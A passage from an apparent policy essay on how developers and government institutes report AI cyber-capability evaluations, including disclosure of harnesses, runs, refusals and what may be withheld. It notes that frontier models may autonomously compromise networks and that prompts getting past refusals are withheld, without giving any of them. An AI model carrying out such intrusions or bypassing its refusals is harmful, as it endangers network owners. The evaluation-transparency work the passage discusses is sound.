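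The NCSC's conclusions were more careful, but they rest on more than this test. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said it was possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own, a judgement that also draws on the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. He expects open-weight models to reach similar skill during 2027, because AISI's work suggests they lag by four to six months. But AISI has said its measured lag doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in capability. The forecast is plausible, but Zero Energy isn't evidence for it, because AISI tested only OpenAI models there.

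### Developers' own reports

OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra covers several items on the list. It states which access tier was used for the cyber results, reports refusals separately, and adds a test of recent flaws to guard against answers the model memorized.

The result closest to Zero Energy is the one in which experts had Astra attack a hardened browser and operating system. To compare the two, a reader would need to know how much the experts steered the model, how many runs it had and what each run cost. AISI's agents had no help from experts. In an earlier statement on Astra, OpenAI gave readers even less to check, saying only that preliminary evaluations were strong enough that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. That is reasonable for an early warning, but nobody could compare it with another model's result.

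Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* is more useful on the harness. It discloses the tools, the number of attempts and the custom format for tool calls. Disclosing the format lets outside readers suspect that it lowered some scores. To judge how far the scores understate the model's ability, readers would also need to know the token limit, the share of runs that reached it and how much effort Meta put into improving the harness.

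Comparing Astra's 100% on ExploitBench with the top Cybench score of 27% in Meta's report can't show how far apart the models are, because the tasks, harnesses and access all differ. Full disclosure of both setups would explain these differences but not remove them. Measuring the gap requires running both models in the same test.

### What testers can reasonably withhold

The forum post *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* says that publishing an evaluation's methods lets outsiders check it and suggest improvements, and lets other companies adopt it. But there are also good reasons to hold some details back.

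The most serious is misuse. Irregular's account of GPT-6 Astra leaves out technical details because some of the flaws the model found may still be present in systems in use. It describes one target only as a widely deployed database system, but still gives the number of challenges solved, so readers learn how well the model did without learning how to repeat the attack. The same caution makes sense for full transcripts of successful intrusions and for prompts that get past refusals.

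Another concern is that published tasks can end up in the training data of later models. NIST has started a programme that scores models on data they haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, though it begins with models that handle images and text. Cyber testers can publish a few sample tasks and keep the rest private, while still reporting how many tasks there are and how long they take skilled people.

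Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their harnesses secret, but they can still run a model in both a public harness and their own and publish both scores. The difference shows how much the private harness adds without revealing how it works. AISI did something similar when it published the gain from two weeks of harness work on one model.

Checking some claims requires seeing the withheld material. A developer can give the full transcripts and settings to a government institute or an outside evaluator, which can then state publicly whether the summary is accurate. This works only if the reviewer is free to disagree in public. The developer can also publish the technical details once the affected software has been fixed.

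Most items on the list need no such arrangement, because knowing a token limit, a number of runs or a count of excluded tasks doesn't help anyone attack a system. The cost per success may be an exception, because it could encourage a criminal who hadn't realised how cheap an attack was. But defenders need that figure too, and a criminal with access to the model could find it by trying. Irregular's account of FrontierCyber didn't name the active safeguards, though doing so would probably carry little risk.
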